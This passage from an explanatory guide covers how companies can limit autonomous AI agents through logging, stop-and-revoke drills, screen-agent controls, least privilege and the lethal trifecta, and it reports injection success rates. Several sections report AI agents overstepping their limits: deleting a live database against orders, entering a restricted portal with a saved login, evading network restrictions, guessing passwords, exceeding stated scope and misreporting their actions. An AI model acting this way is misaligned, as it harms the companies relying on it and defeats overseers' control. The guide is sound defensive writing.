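Comparisons between designs can mislead too. In the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, whose employer also sells agent security, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involve actual harm, against 8% for assistants. This gap is weak evidence against background agents because most of the records on assistants are flaws that researchers found and reported before anyone suffered harm. When the team recalculated the shares for the whole catalogue as if every group had the same mix of demonstrations and real events, they got 45% for fully autonomous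 systems and 42% for assistants. Small numbers make even these figures uncertain, so the case against running agents unattended has to rest on what an agent can do before anyone intervenes.

The tests by Wang and colleagues provide better evidence about causes. They made 108 tests from 96 incidents, and nearly all had a control version that left out the hazard blamed in the original report. One test recreates a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite an order to change nothing. When the agent's routine checks used the same database as the live site, current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs. In the control, the checks used a temporary database, and all 15 runs left the live data intact.

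Across all the tests, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so in 12% of runs on the 63 tests it could complete. These figures apply only where the hazard exists, so they don't predict how often an ordinary run will fail.

One of Wang and colleagues' tests is directly relevant to standing access. It recreated a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a restricted part of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. When a sign-in was saved in the browser, the five models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, although nobody had attacked them or told them to go there. They never entered it in 30 control runs.

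The team also tried adding text to help the agents avoid harm. Most of the harm remained when the text repeated the rule, but a warning that named the specific hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. Someone who knows enough to write such a warning can often remove the hazard instead, for instance by deleting the saved sign-in.

### Logs and alerts

A network administrator told 1Password about a major outage that began when an AI agent used an expired credential. Finding the cause "took forever" because the company kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did.

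OpenAI lists the minimum that a company should log. For one payment by the invoice agent, the entry would cover:

- who or what started the run, which agent carried it out, and for which task
- the context and the policy that applied, with sensitive content left out or shortened
- the action and its destination, such as a payment of €480 to a particular vendor
- any approval, and whether a control allowed or blocked the action
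- the result, including what actually changed
- a reference that links the entry to the company's other security logs

The last two items let an investigator tell a payment the agent attempted from one that went through. Investigators should take this information from the payment system, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done, as Replit's did. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends comparing agents' reports with system logs. In another of its invented scenarios, several agents share payment approvals and each keeps its own partial log, so nobody can tell which one made a mistake. One reference number for the whole job would help prevent this.

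Somebody also has to act on the logs. An alert about the invoice agent should go to a named person who is on duty while the agent runs and has the authority to stop it. If no one is available at night, the company can set the agent to pause automatically after events such as a payment to a new bank account or an unusual number of requests. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow steps that the company has approved in advance, and leave serious or unclear incidents to people.

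### Stopping a run and revoking its access

Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps. After someone ends the invoice agent's run, a token it passed to another service may still work, and revoking the token may not stop work already in progress, such as a payment waiting in the bank's queue. OpenAI therefore wants companies to be able to do both. If incoming email triggers the agent, the next invoice can also start a new run a minute after someone stops the old one.

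OpenAI advises companies to run practice exercises before they give agents broad autonomy. It suggests two, one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data. An exercise for the invoice agent could use a test mailbox, invented vendors and a payment system that moves no real money.

1. **Send the test email.** It contains an invoice and a request to send the vendor list to an outside address. The team notes the time.
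2. **Wait for the alert.** The team records when it arrives, who receives it, and whether that person knows what to do. If the agent's controls block the transfer, the team should still carry on with the drill, since a later attack may get through.
3. **Switch off the trigger.** New emails can then wait in the mailbox without starting more runs.
4. **Stop the run.** This includes any other agents that the invoice agent has started.
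5. **Revoke the credentials.** Someone does this for the mail, accounting and payment systems, and then tries the old tokens to confirm that each system refuses them.
6. **Look for unfinished effects.** The team checks for payments in the queue, scheduled messages and data that has already left.
7. **Repair the damage.** Someone corrects the affected records and removes any notes that the agent saved during the test.
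8. **Reconstruct the run.** A person who didn't design the drill tries to explain it from the logs alone. If they can't, the logs need more detail.
9. **Decide on the restart.** The person responsible confirms that the company has fixed the cause, and only then restores the access and the trigger.

The order can change in a real incident. If an attacker has stolen the agent's token, the team should revoke it before stopping the agent, because the attacker can keep using the token after the agent stops. The team may also be able to remove only part of the agent's access. For example, an invoice agent that has lost its payment permission can still sort invoices. Because this interrupts less work, it is easier for someone to act quickly on a suspicion.

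Switching off the trigger, stopping any runs and revoking the credentials are also the right steps when a company retires an agent. Only one organisation in five has a formal process for this, according to a Cloud Security Alliance survey with the vendor Token Security, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. In the same survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, although 68% were highly confident they could see the agents on their network. A forgotten agent may still hold a working token, and nobody will think to include it in a drill.

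## Agents that operate applications through the screen

The invoice agent depends on connectors, and some systems don't have one. A supplier may publish its invoices only on its web portal, and the company may keep its stock records in an old desktop program that no other software can connect to. A clerk then copies the figures from one to the other. An agent that operates applications through the screen can do this copying instead, but it usually works in the clerk's account, which lets it do much more than copy figures.

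### The screenshot-and-click loop

To download one invoice, the agent goes through the usual loop with pictures of the screen:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the clerk's request.
2. The model works out what the screen shows, for example a list of invoices with a download button beside each.
3. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain position.
4. The harness performs the click, gives the application a moment to respond and takes a new screenshot.
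5. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished, an application crashes or the agent reaches its limit on steps.

Some agents also receive a structured description of the buttons and fields on the screen, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

An agent can identify the right button and still miss it by clicking slightly off target, a problem that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions in its survey of earlier systems. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, includes a travel booking page with a moving pop-up. The agent saw the close button but clicked where it had been a moment earlier. Similarly, an agent might approve the wrong order if a list of orders re-sorted itself before the click.

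### What the agent inherits from a signed-in person

When someone signs in to a web application, it gives their browser a small piece of data called a cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, which lets the application recognise the person until the session ends. An agent in the same browser sends the same cookie, so the application treats its clicks as the person's own. The agent can open every menu and record that the person can. It can also use any other site where the browser is still signed in, which may include the person's email.

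*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) gives an example from ServiceNow, a platform for handling companies' internal IT requests. ServiceNow administrators can switch to acting as another user. An agent without a browser sent what looked like the right request and got a success message, but nothing changed, because the switch depends on the browser's cookies. A browser agent made the switch in two clicks. Across four models, browser agents completed 95% of these tasks and agents without a browser completed none. The agents were following the researchers' instructions, but an agent in an administrator's browser could use the same menu to act as other employees.

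The application's log usually names the account holder, so if an agent working in a clerk's session enters a wrong stock quantity, the log shows that the clerk entered it. The harness may keep its own record, but a list of clicks is hard to interpret. Bechard and colleagues had to exclude browser agents from their audit of unintended changes because a click that submits a form looks the same in the record as one that opens a menu. An investigator would also need the screenshots, unless the agent had its own account.

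Anything on the screen can also carry an injected instruction. A connector can return only the invoice fields the agent needs, while a screenshot of the portal includes adverts, comments, pop-ups and any chat notifications. Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences a browser agent has many actions to choose from, including opening web addresses, filling in forms and downloading files.

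### Screens compared with tool connections

A connector's tool for sending email has a fixed meaning, with separate fields for the recipient, subject and text, so a control outside the model can check the recipient before the email is sent. In contrast, the same click command could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that position on the screen, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. So although a company can limit a screen agent by account, application or website, it can't easily allow one button and forbid another.

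An agent that works through the screen benefits from the protections that designers built for human users. A clerk who deletes a supplier may see a warning about open orders and be able to restore the record from a recycle bin. A connector may delete the record without either protection. The hosting company Railway, for example, had different undo rules for its dashboard and its programming interface (the commands other software uses to control a service).

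These protections only help if the agent uses the screen and pays attention to it. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent that met an unexpected prompt repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the 216 runs examined. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. A company that has its agent work through the screen because of the warnings shown there should therefore withhold tools that let the agent bypass the screen, such as a command line or scripts in the browser.

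An agent with a narrow set of tools may still be able to use all the privileges of its credential. In 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent that had no suitable tool got the data by creating a script that ran on the server with those privileges. Bechard and colleagues conclude that the tools limited what people could ask of the agent but not what the credential allowed. The company therefore has to narrow both the tools and the credential's privileges.

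### The terminal-agent comparison

Bechard and his colleagues all work at ServiceNow. They wanted to know whether agents need elaborate tools or a browser at all, so they compared three ways of reaching the same systems:

- a browser agent, which could read a page's structure as well as its screenshots
- an agent with a ready-made set of tools for each platform
- a terminal agent, which types commands and uses the platform's programming interface directly

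The agents attempted 729 tasks on ServiceNow, GitLab (a platform for software development) and ERPNext (a program for running a business). Typical tasks were creating a record, filtering a list or ordering something from a catalogue. Each task started in a fresh copy of the system, and software checked the result. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average model cost per task.

| Model | Ready-made tools | Browser | Terminal |
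|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The browser and terminal agents succeeded about equally often with three of the four models, but the browser agents cost two to eight times as much. At each step in the browser, the model has to process a large amount of page structure and images.

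The poor results for ready-made tools are weak evidence about connectors in general. The team used public tool sets without changing them, and the ServiceNow set could not do 210 of the 330 tasks on that platform. When the team replaced it with a single tool that could send any request to the platform, Sonnet's success rate rose to 73.5% and Opus's to 79.2%, at a lower cost than any other design with those models. That tool worked well because it removed the limits on what the agent could do, so its success is a poor reason to give it to an agent with standing access. A company that needs an agent for one known job can instead build the few narrow tools that the job requires.

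An average success rate can also hide failures on a recurring job. The ServiceNow tasks came in 33 types with ten variants each, such as the same form with different details. With Opus 4.6, the browser agent completed about 78% of the tasks but completed all ten variants for only 48.4% of the types. With Sonnet 4.6, it completed all ten for 15.6% of the types.

The team audited every request to change something across more than 5,800 runs by the terminal and ready-made-tool agents. On tasks that only asked for information, the terminal agents tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs and the ready-made-tool agents in 2 of 466. One of these tasks was to look up an access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token. When asked to create a single record, the terminal agents created two records in 2 of 200 runs, and the ready-made-tool agents never did. The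 team counted requests but did not compare the systems before and after, so it may have missed some side effects.

These low rates apply to short tasks with no attacker. Bechard and colleagues present their results as evidence about capability and cost, not as proof that terminal agents are ready to work unsupervised on live systems.

### How reliably agents finish long jobs

Most of the tasks in that comparison need only a few steps in one system. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, for which it has to read the company's rules, match receipts to bank charges, find employee details in an old report and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. The agents had up to 500 steps for each task.

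The team reports two scores. The full-completion score counts only tasks in which everything is right at the end, and the partial score gives credit for each requirement met, with about 27 checks per task. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%, at about $25 per task. On the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person two minutes, Opus 4.8 scores 83.5%.

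The full-completion score is more relevant than the partial-credit score for someone approving an agent. An expense claim with the right amounts but a missing receipt gets most of the partial credit, yet the finance team still has to send it back. Unfinished work on a live system can also be worse than no work, because the agent may already have changed some of the records.

Success fell as the tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in this part of the analysis completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could generally click and type well enough, but they forgot requirements, overlooked messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

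Some agents also caused damage while working on their tasks. One uploaded a project to GitLab with a secret key still in its files. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and eventually filled the disk.

Anthropic has released Opus 5 since these tests, so the best current agents may well do better. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tests an agent on the same tasks, but lets it use a command line alongside the screen and has a simulated user answer when a task calls for information or authorisation. But a higher score under those conditions wouldn't show that an agent can do the work through the screen alone, or without a person to ask.

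### Prompt-injection rates by interface

The newest figures come from the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic's safety report on the model. In a browser test with extended thinking on and Anthropic's extra safeguards off, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.70% of cases. The rate was 31.5% for Opus 4.8, 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Rates for models from one supplier can therefore differ more than 30-fold, and a more capable model isn't always safer. A company should check the figure for the exact model it plans to use. The system card also mentions classifiers that can switch a conversation from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, so the older model's weakness may still matter.

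In Anthropic's own software, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly produce no successes in 129 tries. A company that puts the model in its own harness may lack Anthropic's safeguards, in which case the 3.70% rate is the better guide.

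The closest figure for tool use comes from a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against Opus 4.8 in 5.5%. Both rates are lower than in the browser test without safeguards, but by a much smaller margin for Opus 5. The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, so the small difference for Opus 5 doesn't show that browsers are riskier than tools.

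An older model allows a clearer comparison between interfaces. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat summarised as follows:

| Interface | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |

The coding agent worked in a restricted environment, so this isn't a test of business connectors. Still, the same model resisted every attack through tool use and most often gave way through the screen, so a good result for tool use doesn't guarantee a good result for the screen. Opus 5 has probably made these numbers out of date.

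The attack success rate also rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan benchmark, in which a strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed in 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or over 99% of cases. The measured 63% suggests that some situations withstand repeated attacks while others fail quickly, and a company can't tell from the average which kind it has.

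Safeguards outside the model can reduce these rates considerably. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each environment. The share of individual attacks that succeeded was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards made very little difference, so a supplier's claim to have safeguards is not enough without a measured result.

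Few suppliers publish prompt-injection results for agents that operate applications through the screen. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models. Anthropic gave injection results for four interfaces, including browsers and whole computers. OpenAI gave a single score for connectors, based on known attacks, and Google gave no score. Meta used a public set of agent tasks. For many products, a buyer will therefore have to ask the supplier for screen results or commission a test.

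### Keeping the planner away from the screen

Foerster and colleagues tried to remove the main cause of the problem, which is that the model choosing the actions also reads the screen. Their design, based on an earlier system called CaMeL, divides the work between two models:

1. A planner receives the user's request but never sees the screen. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program, with branches for different situations.
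2. A second model looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, such as where a button is or whether a login page is showing.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and uses the answers to choose between its branches.

For the supplier portal, the plan might be to open the site, close any cookie notice, stop if a login page appears, and otherwise find and download the invoice. If an advert contains an instruction to email the company's vendor list to a stranger, the second model may read it, but the plan has no step for sending email and nothing on the screen can add one.

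Agents with this protection complete far fewer tasks. Foerster and colleagues tested the design on the original OSWorld, whose tasks are short. One test used 109 tasks, the same number that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With the defence, the agent solved 28.4% of them on the first attempt and 56.9% in at least one of five attempts. The team's claim that the design keeps up to 57% of performance refers to the five attempts and assumes that someone can pick out the plan that works. On a live system, the failed attempts could have changed some records. The agent also processed 1.88 times as much text as one without the defence.

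The planner has to prepare for everything that might appear, so the plans are long, averaging 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, many of which the agent never used. Foerster and colleagues point out that a person could inspect a plan before it runs, but few clerks could review that much code. The design also can't handle jobs whose next steps appear only on the screen, such as a portal that explains its own returns procedure. An email that changes the requirements halfway through, as in the expense-claim task, would cause a similar problem.

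An attacker can still influence which branch the software takes, which the team calls "branch steering". For example, an advert that resembles a cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious site through a step that the plan already contains. The researchers tried two extra checks, one using the page's underlying code and the other a second opinion from different models, but some attacks got past each. The second opinion also raised the amount of text to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

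The design is therefore most useful for short, predictable jobs such as downloading an invoice. Even for these jobs, the company should limit what each step in the plan can access.

### Limits for a screen agent

Before the agent starts copying invoice figures, the company can put four limits in place.

The company should give the agent its own account in the portal and the stock program, so that the logs show the agent's name instead of the clerk's. The account needs permission to read invoices and change stock quantities, but not administrator rights. Bechard and colleagues recommend the same approach for terminal agents, with read-only access when the job is only to look things up. If the supplier allows just one account per customer, the company should keep the agent's screenshots so it can tell later who did what.

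The agent also needs its own browser profile, which has separate cookies and saved passwords. If it used the clerk's usual profile, it could open her mail and any other site where she is signed in. A separate profile doesn't protect the files on her computer, so a separate computer or virtual machine is safer.

The company should then restrict the agent to the sites it needs, here only the supplier's portal, and enforce the restriction in the browser or the network. An instruction to stay on the portal isn't enough. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found rare cases of the model trying to get around network restrictions, and in at least one case the model fetched a web page with a tool it had been told not to use. An approved site can still display an injected instruction, but the restriction makes it harder for the agent to send data elsewhere.

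Finally, the profile should contain no saved passwords, since an agent may use a saved sign-in without being asked, as in the Medicare test. Removing saved passwords may not be enough if other passwords are weak. During one evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 that had accidentally been logged out of a service tried common passwords, then found another way in that someone had left open. A person can sign the agent in to its own account at the start of the job and end the session afterwards. If the agent has to run overnight, the session will last longer but should still give access only to that account.

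## Setting what an agent is allowed to reach

Giving the screen agent its own account helps only if that account has few permissions. The same is true of the invoice agent's tokens and the connectors behind a skill. Since the 1970s, security engineers have followed the principle of least privilege, which is that an account should have only the permissions its work requires. A team can apply this principle to an agent in seven steps. The team lists the actions the job needs, sorts them by consequence, chooses whose identity the agent will use, issues credentials that expire with the task, keeps secrets away from the model, enforces the limits in the affected systems, and reviews all of this when a tool changes.

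### From the job to a list of permissions

To list the actions an agent needs, someone can follow a dozen past invoices through the accounts department and write down every record a clerk opened or changed. This tends to give a shorter list than asking what the agent might need one day. Rare tasks are better left to the clerk. A clerk may set up a new vendor only twice a year, but an agent allowed to do this would have the permission on every run, including one that starts with a forged invoice.

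The team then sorts the list. As OpenAI points out, searching tickets, changing records, sending things outside and administering a service carry different risks, even when one familiar product offers all four. For the invoice agent, the result could look like this:

| Kind of action | Examples | Does the agent get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open invoices, purchase orders and vendor records | Yes, but only in accounts payable |
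| Drafting | Prepare a payment, save an unsent reply | Yes |
| Committing | Release a payment, send a reply | Only payments that match an approved purchase order |
| Administering | Add a vendor, change bank details, grant access | No |

Whether an action counts as drafting depends on what other software does with the draft. If the accounting program releases every prepared payment at six in the evening, an agent that prepares a payment has in effect made it. Goel describes the same problem in software development, where an agent in a restricted environment may be able to start a release process that runs with much wider privileges than the agent has. The list should therefore include anything each action triggers.

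### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent makes every request to a mail server or payment system under some identity. It can use its own account or authority that a person has delegated to it. For delegation, Goel recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which let the agent act with a user's authority but not exceed it.

| | The agent's own identity | Delegated user authority |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Logs name the agent, but may not show who asked for the work | Logs name the person, but may not show that an agent did the work |
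| Pooled authority | The account collects the permissions that all its users' tasks need, and anyone who can instruct the agent may be able to use them | Each request can reach only what that person can reach, which for a senior manager may be a great deal |
| Revocation | Disabling one account cuts off the agent for everyone | The company has to withdraw each person's grant separately, but can cut off one user without stopping the others |

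The more serious problem with giving a shared agent its own account is that colleagues can use it to get data they can't open themselves. To limit this, the company can give each department a separate agent, or have the platform check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's.

The company can avoid both gaps in the audit trail by recording the agent and the person in the same log entry, as OpenAI recommends.

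Delegated authority usually suits an assistant that works on request, because the person is there and the assistant needs no more access than they have. A nightly job is better off with its own narrow account. If it ran on the office manager's authority, it could stop when she left the company, or gain access to payroll when she moved to human resources. Goel also notes that the on-behalf-of tokens used for delegation need extra infrastructure and can hinder work when their scope is narrow.

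### Credentials that expire with the task

An account with narrow permissions can still be usable at any time. OpenAI recommends credentials that are short-lived and limited to a single system. Someone who steals the invoice agent's credential for reading purchase orders then can't use it to make payments, and it soon stops working. When the agent needs to do something sensitive that its credential doesn't cover, OpenAI wants it to request a new grant or a stronger approval, so that its access can't grow unnoticed.

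Expiring credentials give little protection during a task, because an agent works quickly and an attacker who manipulates it may need only a few minutes. They also require a service, often called a credential broker, that can issue them at night when nobody is there to sign in. The broker has standing access of its own, but a company can protect one broker more carefully than dozens of agents, and the broker can reject requests that don't belong to a current task.

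Many connectors use a short-lived access token and a longer-lived "refresh token" for obtaining new ones. A supplier may truthfully say its access tokens last an hour while its servers hold refresh tokens that work for months. A buyer should ask how long the whole connection lasts, where the supplier keeps the refresh tokens, and how the customer can cancel them.

The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens shows why it matters what an agent is allowed to reach. Drift was a chat product for company websites, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens for these connections to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. They also searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

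The attackers didn't have to manipulate a language model or steal an employee's password. Requiring a second factor when employees signed in made no difference, because the customers had approved the connection long before. Each customer's potential loss depended on how much its token could access and what staff had pasted into the records. If a chat product only needed to create new sales contacts, a token limited to that would have exposed far less. An overly broad token also contributed to the loss of PocketOS's database, although no attacker was involved.

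### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

A model's context is all the text it works from at a given moment. If that text includes a password, the model can repeat it in an email or a tool request, and an attacker can request it through an injected instruction. OpenAI therefore recommends that a credential manager or another trusted service handle credentials outside the context. The model writes a request such as "look up purchase order 4417", and software then adds the credential.

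Secrets can also get into the agent's context by accident. In one of Goel's examples, a tool fails and produces an error log containing the keys to other services, and the agent reads the log to find out what went wrong. So the company also has to remove secrets from logs, error messages, and any settings the agent's tools can read.

Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1 suggests that removing secrets from an agent's environment is worth the effort. With the secrets removed, the agent accessed none in ten runs and still completed every task. Filtering planted instructions out of the content worked less well, and the agent still misbehaved in five of ten runs. Removing secrets avoids the need to recognise planted instructions, which Goel explains are hard to tell apart from the legitimate text around them.

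### Why written instructions are not enough

Limits written into an agent's instructions can fail because the agent can misread them or give priority to an injected instruction. Some models also ignore limits that they have understood correctly. It's still tempting to rely on instructions to save work, since "Only pay approved invoices" takes a minute to write and a rule in the payment system may take a week to arrange.

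In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could carry on with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done, but less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that keeping an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles is difficult. Other suppliers are likely to face the same trade-off, because companies want agents that don't give up.

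The press coverage includes no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, but there are figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested that model in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued even though the instructions explicitly said that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless.

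These simulations ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a test, so the rates don't predict how often an invoice agent would exceed its instructions. But the results show that a newer model from the same supplier can stay within scope less reliably than its predecessor. A company that relies on instructions should therefore retest them before changing models.

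OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the invoice agent, that mostly means the payment system and the mail server:

| Instruction to the agent | Enforced limit |
|---|---|
| Pay only approved invoices | The payment system requires a matching purchase order |
| Never change a vendor's bank details | The agent's account can't write to that field |
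| Write only to the supplier concerned | The mail server accepts only the address in the vendor's record |
| Don't download anything from the internet | The network blocks every destination except the systems the job uses |
| Ask someone if an invoice looks odd | No full equivalent, though the payment system can hold unusual amounts |

The last row shows why instructions are still useful. No fixed rule can describe everything that might look odd about an invoice, so a good instruction will catch some cases that the limits miss. A company can also use a second model to review the agent's actions, but OpenAI warns against relying on this check alone to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

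Enforced limits can have gaps too. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work without internet access reached a public chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Before an agent goes live, a company should test each limit by attempting the forbidden action with the agent's own credentials.

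### Reviewing the agent when a tool changes

An update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. OpenAI recommends that companies keep any new action switched off until the tool's owner has reviewed it. This is easier if the company approves tools one by one and blocks the rest. If it has approved an entire accounting connector, the agent may get a new payment tool as soon as the supplier releases it.

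As with a skill, the owner can check the update against a written record of what the tool is expected to do. An entry for the invoice agent might read "looks up purchase orders, changes nothing". If an update makes that entry false, the company has a reason to repeat the review.

### Permissions that are harmless until they combine

The owner also has to check what a new tool makes possible in combination with the tools the agent already has. Suppose an agent answers suppliers' questions about late payments by reading incoming mail, looking up payment records and sending replies. A clerk needs the same three permissions, and each looks reasonable in an access review. But a dishonest supplier could send an email with a hidden request for a competitor's prices, and the agent might look them up and include them in its reply.

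Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside that an attacker could use to steal the data

If any one of them is missing, an attacker can't steal data this way. The company could limit the late-payment agent to the record of the supplier who emailed it, which leaves little worth stealing. It could replace free-form emails with a web form that accepts only an invoice number. Or it could have the agent save its replies as drafts for a clerk to send.

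The outbound channel is the hardest of the three to find. Willison points out that a tool can pass data to an attacker by making a web request, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click, so an agent without a tool meant for sending data may still be able to send it out. A single connector can also supply the whole trifecta. A GitHub connector, for example, could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

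Suppliers usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but no supplier can do this for a company that combines tools from several sources. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks, and calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

The trifecta covers data theft but not other harms. If an agent pays the wrong account because of a forged invoice, the company loses money even though no private data has left. An agent can also delete records by mistake, with no outsider involved.

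Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful actions. It advises that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

If the job needs all three, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. Meta gives an example for each permitted pair. A travel assistant with A and B searches the web and has access to the customer's details, so it asks the customer to confirm every booking. A research assistant with A and C browses freely, but in an isolated browser with no saved sign-ins. A coding agent with B and C works on live systems, and a filter lets it read only material by trusted authors.

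The invoice agent reads outsiders' invoices, opens vendor records and makes payments. It has all three properties, so it is the design that most needs a limit, and it can't run unsupervised under the rule. But Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background processes, because human approval may be disruptive or ineffective there.

In a November 2025 post, *New prompt injection papers*, Willison also objected that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change things as "safe", even though an agent with both can do harm without access to private data. For example, an attacker could get the research assistant to post abuse on a public forum under the company's name.

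The Rule of Two also doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges, as Meta acknowledges. The Replit agent that deleted a live database could access and change a sensitive system, but it would probably have passed the rule because no outsider's text played a part in the deletion. A company that follows only this rule would miss the kind of failure behind most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected.

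Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. It might start on the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its outbound channel before it gets access to them. But limits that apply to one session can fail if the agent saves notes from the web and a later session loads them, because any attacker's text in them then enters a session that is supposed to contain only trusted material. Two agents that share a record can cause the same problem.

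### How agents extend each other's reach

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is necessary for agents but misses two problems because it covers only each identity's own permissions.

A gatekeeper agent that handles access requests may be unable to open the payroll files but able to approve someone else's access to them. A permission review would show that it has no payroll access, which is true but misleading. If a second agent supplies the evidence for the gatekeeper's decisions, an attacker who controls that agent can get a request approved without compromising the gatekeeper.

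The other problem is composition, meaning that what an agent can bring about depends partly on which other agents it can influence. Parisel assumes that one agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Messages allow influence in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer.

Parisel proposes a number for how far apart two permissions are in the company's structure. (The paper calls it a "compositional blast radius", but it is a different measure from OpenAI's blast radius.) For permissions *a* and *b* on different resources, it is

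d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and depends on the more sensitive of the two resources.

Suppose an agent can read invoices, change vendor records and read the customer database. Invoices and vendor records belong to accounts payable, which is part of finance and so has a depth of 2. The customer database belongs to sales, so the smallest unit it shares with the other two is the whole company. Vendor records and the customer database are both sensitive, with *F* = 1.75.

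| Pair of permissions | D | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, change vendor records | 2 | 1.75 × 1/32 | 0.055 |
| Read invoices, read customer database | 0 | 1.75 × 1/2 | 0.875 |
| Change vendor records, read customer database | 0 | 1.75 × 1/2 | 0.875 |

The company sets a maximum for each agent, 0.5 in Parisel's example. An agent with the two accounts-payable permissions stays well below it, but adding access to the customer database puts the agent above the maximum.

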